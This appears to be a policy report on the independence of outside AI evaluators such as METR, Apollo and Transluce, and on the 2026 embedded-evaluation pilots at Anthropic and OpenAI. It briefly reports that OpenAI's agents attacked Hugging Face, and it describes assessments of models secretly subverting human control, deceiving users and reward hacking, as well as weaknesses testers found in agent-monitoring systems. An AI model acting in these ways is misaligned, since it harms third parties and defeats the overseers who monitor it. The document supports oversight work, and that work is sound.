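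METR's study had only four named participants, so percentages mean little, and a single company's withdrawal could remove the worst case from the results. There is no evidence that a fifth company joined the pilot and left. If one had, METR's findings about the four would still be true, but readers could easily mistake them for findings about the whole industry.

The right to leave probably also affected METR's negotiations with the companies that stayed. If METR refused to remove a passage, the company could withdraw all its information, and METR could not have told the public why. The company did not need to mention this for METR to take it into account. The company's leverage was greatest while they were negotiating what METR could disclose, because the right lapsed once the company had approved the disclosure of any of its information. This may help explain METR's high bar for contesting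 redactions.

Silent exit is also unfair to companies that never took part, because outsiders cannot tell them apart from companies that joined, disliked the findings and left.

METR gives the exit option as an example of how its need for good relationships shaped the pilot. The concession is defensible as a way to get four rivals into a first study with no established template. A milder version would let the evaluator publish how many companies started and how many finished, without naming them, but with so few leading developers, people would soon start guessing which ones had dropped out.

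### Money, free access and personal ties

METR has done more than most evaluators to avoid depending on developers for money. It takes no payment for its evaluations, and donations cover most of its costs. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic funders, raised about $38 million for joint work by METR and the research organisation RAND, of which about $17 million was for METR, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). By 14 August 2026, METR had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

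With that much money, METR does not need any developer's fee to survive, though it may still need the money to keep its staff. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at the leading AI companies, and so competes with them for talent. No funding rule can remove the pressure this creates, because a researcher who may want a job at a developer one day has a personal reason not to offend it.

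METR also accepts many free tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill for the use of their models. It uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a company cut off the supply, METR could pay for some of this use from donations.

METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports on companies. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but it does not change the writers' incentives. METR's ban on donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies is stricter, since it removes the conflict. However, METR does not mention investors in those companies in its summary of the ban.

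Paid evaluators have more to lose, because in the example above each lost evaluation would also be a lost fee. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the result, which protects the assessment it is working on, but the next contract can still depend on whether the client liked the last report. Factories in Gujarat, India, chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who had the same incentive and often underreported emissions. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop AI companies from shopping around for favourable auditors, and describe the search for other ways to pay auditors as urgent.

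Even a large firm that can afford to lose a client may have close ties to the developers it evaluates. The consultancy Accenture has thousands of other customers, but Kalkar and colleagues report that it set up its AI evaluation practice in partnership with Anthropic, one of the companies it now evaluates. They conclude that the developer controls the terms whether it pays the evaluator or only agrees to take part. Payment adds a conflict of interest. Unpaid work can still come with limits on what the evaluator reports, and it gives developers no incentive to seek independent evaluation.

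### Is METR a meaningful check on Anthropic?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company should give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argued that METR is not a meaningful check on the company.

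Gyges's most serious objection is that METR's staff are too close to Anthropic's. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR probably would too under similar rules.

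Gyges also doubts METR's financial independence, arguing that free tokens are worth millions of dollars and that the donations are more closely tied to Anthropic than they appear. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which had funding from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic organisation then called Open Philanthropy. Gyges writes that Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR has mostly cut its direct tie to Coefficient Giving, but Gyges reports that its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits having no proof.

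The remaining objections are that METR has about 35 employees, against thousands at Anthropic, and that Anthropic gives METR access voluntarily and so can withdraw it. Gyges argues that METR's people know this and will "play nice".

The objection about revocable access is correct, and the worked example shows this mechanism. METR has disclosed the social ties, but Gyges does not identify a finding that they changed. The funding argument is weaker. Even if all $10 million was part of the $71 million that METR raised in 2026, it would be about a seventh of the total, and it reached METR through an intermediary. On staffing, Gyges jokes that METR might not have enough model evaluators for a poker game. That is probably an exaggeration, since METR's website lists 27 technical staff, but 27 people still could not supervise Anthropic the way a regulator supervises a bank.

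Gyges also accuses METR of letting a false comparison stand, but METR had been telling people since 2024 that it was not an auditor. Nine days after Gyges's post, Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff writing in a personal capacity, objected to the language too. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she worried that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature, because the science of loss-of-control risk is too young and companies do not make safety claims that outsiders can cleanly check. That is a good reason to reject the comparison with bank supervision, but it does not answer the charge about METR's ties to Anthropic.

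METR's review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report is the best evidence against the claim that METR holds back criticism. Anthropic argued in the report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR replied that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion.

Much of the criticism was about a survey in which Anthropic asked staff how they used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR also pointed out that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research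 to a dangerous degree well before it automated research completely.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. After Anthropic prepared changes to the report, METR still found the case inadequate in an updated review. It also published its original review and advised readers to use that one.

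Anthropic continued to give METR access after the critical review. METR's next evaluations of Anthropic models included Claude Mythos 5.1, which it could access for ten business days with the model's reasoning visible. On 15 October, five months after the review, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic also sent Apollo checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, although Apollo had advised against deploying an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

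These cases suggest that a critical report does not always reduce an evaluator's chance of renewal by much, but they are weaker evidence about reports that would seriously hurt a developer. METR's May review agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, and it appeared three months after Opus 4.6 went on sale, so it did not threaten a launch. Apollo's advice was much harsher, but Anthropic could say that the advice concerned a version it never released. By October, Anthropic had also publicly promised stronger outside assessment, which would have made it embarrassing to drop its best-known evaluator. A less prominent organisation could not count on the same treatment.

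Some critics think that evaluators help developers even when their evaluations are candid. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post by a writer worried about extinction from superintelligent AI, argues that the work of Apollo, METR and UK AISI has ended up helping the AI companies. Publishing a candid evaluation could do this by making a release look supervised when nobody had the power to stop it.

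### Whether developers punish critics

No one has proven that a developer has ever withdrawn an evaluation organisation's access to punish a critical report. In its admissions, METR describes its own caution, not a company's threat to end the relationship. OpenAI did remove Nathan Labenz from the GPT-4 red team, but he was an unpaid individual who had published nothing, and OpenAI could point to his conversations with outsiders as the reason.

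It would be hard to tell whether a developer was punishing an evaluator for criticism. The developer could leave the evaluator out of testing for the next model, or offer it three days instead of three weeks, and blame the launch schedule, perhaps truthfully. Public lists of evaluations don't help much, because a gap can mean that the developer refused, that the evaluator had no time, or that neither side asked. For example, METR's list of reports shows no evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but the list also omits METR's work on Mythos 5.1, and METR was busy with the Frontier Risk Report that spring.

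A lack of known punishments would not show that evaluators speak freely, either, because there would also be none if every evaluator avoided the kind of report that developers would punish. METR's May review, which called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, shows that at least one evaluator does publish serious criticism. But in the same month, METR admitted that it had avoided inviting comparisons between Anthropic and its rivals in the Frontier Risk Report.

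Evaluators could make any punishment easier to detect by keeping a dated record of each access request and the developer's answer. One refusal after a harsh report would prove little. But if developers regularly refused or shortened access after harsh reports and seldom after mild ones, scheduling would be a much less plausible explanation.

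## What changed when evaluators were given places inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026?

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. An embedded evaluator can study a model during training, read internal records, and ask staff what those records mean. By early December METR had completed an assessment at Anthropic, and OpenAI had agreed to pilots with four organisations. One of the four, Apollo Research, had already said publicly that OpenAI had given it much less than it expected.

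### The September promises

The promises followed a wave of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that nobody testing a final checkpoint could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model. An evaluator with only API access cannot test whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model or how the company responds to worrying behaviour.

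Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators as part of a larger plan. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he urged AI companies to slow down. His first concern was that AI does a growing share of the work of developing its successors. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as the plan's first step. Starting there makes sense because a company that slows down will want to know that its rivals have too, and outsiders who see only finished models cannot tell how quickly a company is developing the next one.

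OpenAI's Sam Altman responded on 12 September by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. OpenAI also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and later presented its pilots as a way of meeting them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible, but notes that OpenAI mentioned the Accord and not Altman's pledge, which he considers much stronger.

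On 22 September, OpenAI said outside groups could assess its models during training as well as before launch, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). It also published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle is that the company should have time to fix findings before an assessor publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible for a flaw that an attacker could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding about how OpenAI trained a model, where it would mainly spare the company embarrassment.

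At the end of the month, Apollo welcomed the companies' commitments but warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave the evaluators' findings little weight in decisions. None of the terms evaluators have announced since then requires a company to act on those findings.

### The terms METR asked for

On 14 October, METR published its own principles in *Our approach to working with AI companies*, to which it now refers readers for the conditions on which it works with developers. METR applied these principles in its two November reports on Anthropic. Anthropic may redact any non-public information, but METR may tell readers whether the company has done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

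Under these terms Anthropic no longer had the veto that it had held over METR's review of 20 October.

On 14 October METR also proposed a standard way to assess how well a company monitors its own AI agents. OpenAI has provisionally agreed to such an assessment.

### METR's assessment at Anthropic

Six of METR's staff received the employee-like access that Anthropic announced on 15 October. By then, METR had been working on a large assessment of the company for two months, so the September promises explain only part of the depth of its November findings. In March, METR had reported on an earlier, shorter project inside Anthropic, in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the company's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

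The new assessment examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more, a company's models could improve faster than anyone can test them or prepare for them. Outsiders can see some of this in a developer's benchmark scores, but the scores do not show how many people and how much computing power it took to achieve them, or how much of the work the company's own models did.

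Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked on the estimate at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held around fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

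METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes the judgment to most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

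The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress, at the old pace, in the past year.

| How METR measured the change in pace | Ratio of new pace to old | Progress in one year, at the old pace |
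|---|---|---|
| AECI, main estimate | 1.9 | about 1 year 11 months |
| AECI, 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 1 year 6 months to 2 years 10 months |
| Other reasonable ways to do the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1 year 1 month to 2 years 11 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | about 1 year 5 months |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The range of results from other ways of doing the analysis matters at least as much, because at 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration. A sceptical reader could therefore accept METR's data and still doubt its conclusion.

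METR also had to judge how much of the acceleration was due to AI, since a company can also speed up by hiring people or buying chips. It guessed that AI accounted for a majority, perhaps about 80%, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. If the pace had exactly doubled and the causes simply added up, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra year's worth of progress and other factors for 0.2, so without AI's contribution Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace.

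News coverage left out much of this uncertainty. AP (2026) reported that, according to an independent monitoring group, Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That is a fair one-sentence summary, but METR's estimate was about well-specified tasks, which are easier to measure than the rest of what a model does. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), METR's report raised concern about AI that builds more powerful AI by itself, and some people in the field called for new regulation.

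### What Anthropic removed

METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But METR said at the top of the assessment that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions". Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It says the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. However, it found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic had asked it to remove, so in those cases readers may have only a vague idea of what is missing.

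Anthropic's reason for redacting is stronger for this assessment than it would be for most others. Suppose METR had seen records showing that one way of using AI agents had halved the time needed for a certain kind of experiment. The records would be excellent evidence that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but rivals could also use them to speed up their own. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast would have a reason to want them kept secret, and so would an Anthropic shareholder. Since the same redactions serve both safety and commercial interests, outsiders cannot tell from them which Anthropic cared about more.

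The hidden evidence probably did not settle the question. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure. METR's final range of roughly 1.3 to 3 is also not much narrower than the range readers can see from the benchmark analysis alone. Still, a second opinion is most useful when evidence is ambiguous, because readers have to trust both that METR reported the evidence correctly and that it weighed it well, when other experts might read it differently.

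### The public and private Risk Reports

METR published a companion review on the same day, covering the part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report that deals with automated research. Anthropic had given METR a private version of the report, so METR could compare it with the public one.

In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

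Anthropic can fairly say that its public statement matched its best estimate. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, a tiny difference beside the uncertainty in any such estimate. Someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" might imagine 1.3 or 1.5, and would not learn that the company thought it might already have passed 2. The omission matters because METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. (The 1.97 is close to METR's own 1.9, but the two figures may draw on some of the same data, so one does not confirm the other.)

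This is probably the clearest benefit of embedding so far. An evaluator with only the public report and API access could not have discovered the difference. Even one who checked Anthropic's redactions might have missed it, because the problem was partly in how Anthropic worded its conclusion. Anthropic deserves some credit for leaving in METR's account of the private version, which it could presumably have removed because its redaction right covered all non-public information.

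### Evidence or verdicts

Six weeks earlier, in the same post in which she objected to talk of "auditing", Cotra had argued that outside investigators should spend less effort on checking companies' claims and more on producing evidence, and should publish as much of it as they could. She called this "evidence transparency". Readers would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but they could use the published evidence to judge hard scientific questions for themselves instead of relying on the evaluators' judgment.

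She expected this to have three benefits, and METR's assessment did unevenly on them.

Publication would let companies learn from one another. Cotra wrote that they mostly learn about each other's work from what is public, because competitors find it very hard, socially and legally, to exchange detailed information in private. She had in mind practical matters such as how to train a model to behave well or how to monitor it. Anthropic's redactions were meant to prevent rivals from learning things that would help them go faster. In principle, a company could serve both aims by publishing how it monitors its agents but not how it speeds up its research. But in an assessment of research speed, most of the useful evidence is likely to be the kind that Anthropic wants to keep secret.

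Outside scientists would also be able to join the debate about safety standards. Cotra values them partly because they would suffer from a catastrophe but stand to gain much less from moving fast than companies' employees do. METR gave them a reasonable start by publishing the benchmark estimate and showing how much it changed under other assumptions. They have much less evidence for assessing the 80% figure, which is a guess that drew on internal evidence.

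The benefit that suffered most was outsiders' ability to judge evaluators. Cotra argued that if an evaluator explains its evidence and methods, outsiders can tell whether it is competent and tough, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. METR explained its methods in some detail, but readers cannot see most of the best evidence, so they cannot tell whether METR was too kind to Anthropic, too harsh, or about right.

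Cotra accepted that redactions for intellectual property would make perfect transparency impossible. As an example of what could be done, she cited METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which METR wrote an appendix on its methods but did not share its prompts or code. She thought a careful reader of that report could interpret the evidence about as well as she could. The Anthropic assessment fell well short of that standard, even if each redaction was justified, but METR was open about the gaps, so readers can see how far short it fell.

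### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It said they would get some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the assessment, including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the staff responsible for the work. The assessments focus on models in training and in internal use, the stages that evaluators had found hardest to examine from outside.

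The four organisations will do different jobs. Apollo will investigate whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR intends to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR would choose its own priorities, sample checkpoints from the run, and read the monitoring records, within the access that OpenAI agrees to. It had already done related work at OpenAI. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents.

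Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Outside evaluators had long asked to do this kind of white-box work. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal shows that Goodfire values being separate, but its work for OpenAI is still not an independent check, so not all four assessors should be counted as auditors.

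Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking. An outsider can do this only with access to the tests.

### Apollo's terms

Apollo planned to send six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. If all six worked full time, that would be about 104 person-weeks, nearly four times the work METR put into its assessment at Anthropic. Apollo intends to publish one report on whether training gave models an incentive to subvert human control, and another on OpenAI's evaluations, its internal use of models and whether it would detect subversion. Each report will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

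According to Apollo's summary of what it may publish, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the deal.

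OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to drop a finding because it looks bad, so press coverage saying that OpenAI can withhold unfavourable evidence is only partly right. Suppose Apollo finds that a reward used in training encouraged a model to hide its intentions. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the description of the reward because its training methods are confidential, which might leave the public with an alarming conclusion and no evidence for it. When evidence is both damaging and confidential, it is difficult to prove that OpenAI wanted it removed because it was damaging. Apollo's best defence would be to tell readers that the missing evidence was important.

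More unusually, Apollo may not publish information based on what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

An employee's statements need checking because an engineer may misremember a training run or know only part of the story, and a report that repeated the mistake could mislead readers. A newspaper or financial auditor would usually look for a second source rather than require the company's confirmation. Apollo can do the same if OpenAI lets it see the relevant records. The confirmation rule therefore mainly harms evaluators with narrow access, because OpenAI would control both the confirmation and the records that could replace it.

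NPR reports that OpenAI also pre-approves certain employees to speak to Apollo. If anyone else contacts the assessors, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to raise a worry privately would therefore have reason to think the company would find out.

### Transluce's terms

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of any of these agreements. It describes a six-week pilot, due to start in early December, in which Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI's offices with a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only. They will be able to read the models' raw chain of thought. They will also see a selection of OpenAI's alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.

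Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies the devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and may screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. It would need to vet anyone with access to unreleased models, but it could also use this power to keep out a known critic. Transluce does not mention a specific right to appeal a rejection.

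Two of the terms are better than what evaluators have usually had. First, Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers can then tell whether Transluce looked for a problem and missed it or was never able to look. Second, Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Transluce will also give the committee the unredacted report. The committee is still part of OpenAI's structure, but its members can at least compare that report with the redacted version.

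However, while embedding has given Transluce access to models that OpenAI uses only internally, Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about them. Both METR and Apollo have argued that some of the worst risks arise during internal use, long before a release. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its users far more often than the released ones, it could tell the committee but not the public. OpenAI's earlier contracts with testers similarly made all findings about unreleased models confidential.

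Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It calls the pilot a first step, and both sides plan to follow it with a larger assessment in early 2027.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Most of the critics accept that the four assessments are worth doing. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for voluntarily choosing credible partners for valuable investigations, but argued that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. The critics object that the evaluators are working like contractors who have been told what to investigate, without an employee's freedom to follow a question wherever it leads.

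Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, an AI safety research group, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations really seemed free to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff are likely to discuss a strange result before anyone decides whether it belongs in an official record. Von Arx also valued interviews because staff can point out what an investigator has overlooked.

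OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen because they matter most to the safety claims being assessed.

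This is a reasonable defence of a pilot, because a company that has never hosted outside investigators can learn from a limited project first. But Altman had promised employee-like access, and at least one of OpenAI's own partners says it does not have such access. OpenAI could have avoided much of the criticism by calling the programme a first stage towards that promise and giving a date for the remaining access.

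The dispute sharpened in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the whole scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen also said OpenAI was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking.

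The disagreement seems to be about what "initial" meant. If OpenAI meant to start with one part of one training run and add more soon, then Meinke described the start of the project as if it were the whole. But what OpenAI's announcement had promised for the first stage of Apollo's work included models and checkpoints, both in the plural, evaluation results, and behaviour that its monitors had flagged. If Meinke's account is accurate, OpenAI's offer is hard to reconcile with that list.

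The scope matters because of what Apollo has agreed to assess. OpenAI makes four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive for subversion;
- strong tests do not bring subversion out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

One well-chosen part of a training run might reveal a counterexample to the claim about incentives, but it could not show that the rest of the training contained none. It would also include little or nothing about how models behaved when OpenAI's staff used them. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access on offer "is insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". That seems right if the offer is as narrow as Meinke described. Apollo could still publish a useful report, but it would have to leave most of the claims unresolved.

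The dispute also bears on a disagreement between evaluators. Apollo wants embedded evaluations to verify or falsify developers' safety claims, whereas Cotra thinks such claims are still too imprecise for this. Apollo's method lets everyone see when the access does not match the claim, as Nightingale did here, but a developer might get credit for the claims it chose to make while nobody investigates the ones it left out.

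EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of Apollo's standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo was still negotiating with OpenAI on 5 December. The public learned about the problem from Apollo within weeks, whereas METR had no right to disclose its findings publicly when it tested GPT-4 under an NDA in 2023.

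### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, five weeks before it announced the assessors. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI announced the dismissals on 9 October and attributed them to a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

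The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. NPR described him as OpenAI's technical point of contact for the two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, which supports part of his account. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

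The public evidence does not show who is right. Korbak's role would have required him to share some confidential information with METR, but would not have entitled him to share everything. OpenAI has not published what it says he and the others disclosed. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule while trying to give outside investigators information they thought was important.

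Even if this is never settled, other OpenAI employees have a reason to say as little as possible to embedded evaluators. They now know that the company dismissed an official contact for outside evaluators, and that he says his communications with one of them were the reason. California's SB 53 does not protect reports made to outside evaluators, so an employee could have a legal right to report a danger to the government and still risk dismissal for describing it to Apollo.

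OpenAI's list of approved employees could help a little here, because people on it know that the company permits the conversation, which may be more than Korbak could be sure of. But the list doesn't specify what they may say, and it makes them easier to identify. If Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm something it heard from one of a few approved employees, managers may be able to guess who said it. A written promise not to punish anyone for answering an assessor's questions in good faith would do more to encourage honest answers.

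Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the firings expose the dangers of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and sees the case from their side. Korbak, who also has an obvious grievance, focused on the November programme. He called Altman's pledge "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", and said embedded auditing would work only if auditors had real employee-level access and were not hired to do a specific job.

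### The two companies' terms

The table compares METR's completed assessment at Anthropic with the two OpenAI pilots whose terms are best documented. A dash means the sources do not give the term.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Evaluators | Equal to about 2.5 full-time people | Six people | Number not given; OpenAI approves each one |
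| Access | Private Risk Report; data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use | Announced: selected models, checkpoints, training records and monitoring systems. Apollo says the offer covers much less | A handful of models with raw chain of thought; selected alignment tests; transcripts; safety documents |
| Talking to staff | About 15 interviews | Approved staff; Apollo must tell OpenAI before substantive talks with others | — |
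| Publishing what staff say | — | Only with OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | — |
| Company's power over the report | May redact any non-public information; no veto | May request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | May request redaction of non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator may tell readers | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |
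| Payment | None, but free tokens | — | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Who receives the unredacted report | — | — | The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Result by 5 December 2026 | Assessment and companion review published | Scope in dispute; two reports planned | One report planned |

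## What can testers do without the developer's permission?

Every arrangement described so far depends on the developer's consent, but anyone who pays for an account can ask a released model the same question in dozens of languages, check how often it gets facts wrong, or try to talk it out of its refusals. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists flaws that outside researchers found in released models. Some safeguards were weaker in languages with little training data, and customers could remove some safety training through the developer's own fine-tuning service.

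In 2026 ordinary testers had to wait longer for some of the strongest models because developers gave selected partners access first, in some cases after the US government had intervened. For example, when METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol came out, these testers could not yet use the model to check the report's findings.

### What the terms of service forbid

Customers accept the developer's terms of service, though they don't sign an NDA. The table compares OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users outside most of Europe, with Anthropic's *Usage Policy* as it stood in late November 2026, which covers all of Anthropic's users.

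| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Testing safeguards | Users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" | No jailbreaking "without prior authorization from Anthropic" |
| Usage limits | Users may not "circumvent any rate limits or restrictions" | No use of several accounts to avoid detection or get round guardrails |
| Countries | No use in places under a US embargo | Use only in regions that Anthropic supports |
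| Competing products | No use of output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI" | No training of an AI model on outputs without permission |
| Suspension | For a breach, or for use that "could cause risk or harm"; users can appeal | Anthropic may limit, suspend or end access if it suspects a breach |

The bans on probing safeguards affect safety testers most. Jailbreaking means tricking a model into producing what its safeguards should block, and testers usually have to try it to find out whether the safeguards work. Under both companies' terms, an uninvited tester who does this could lose their account. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement for API customers contains a similar ban and lets OpenAI suspend access without notice when it considers this reasonably necessary.

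Usage limits make rare behaviour hard to study. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 tries, a tester needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With a limit of 1,000 requests a day, that would take a month, and opening more accounts to speed it up could break the rules.

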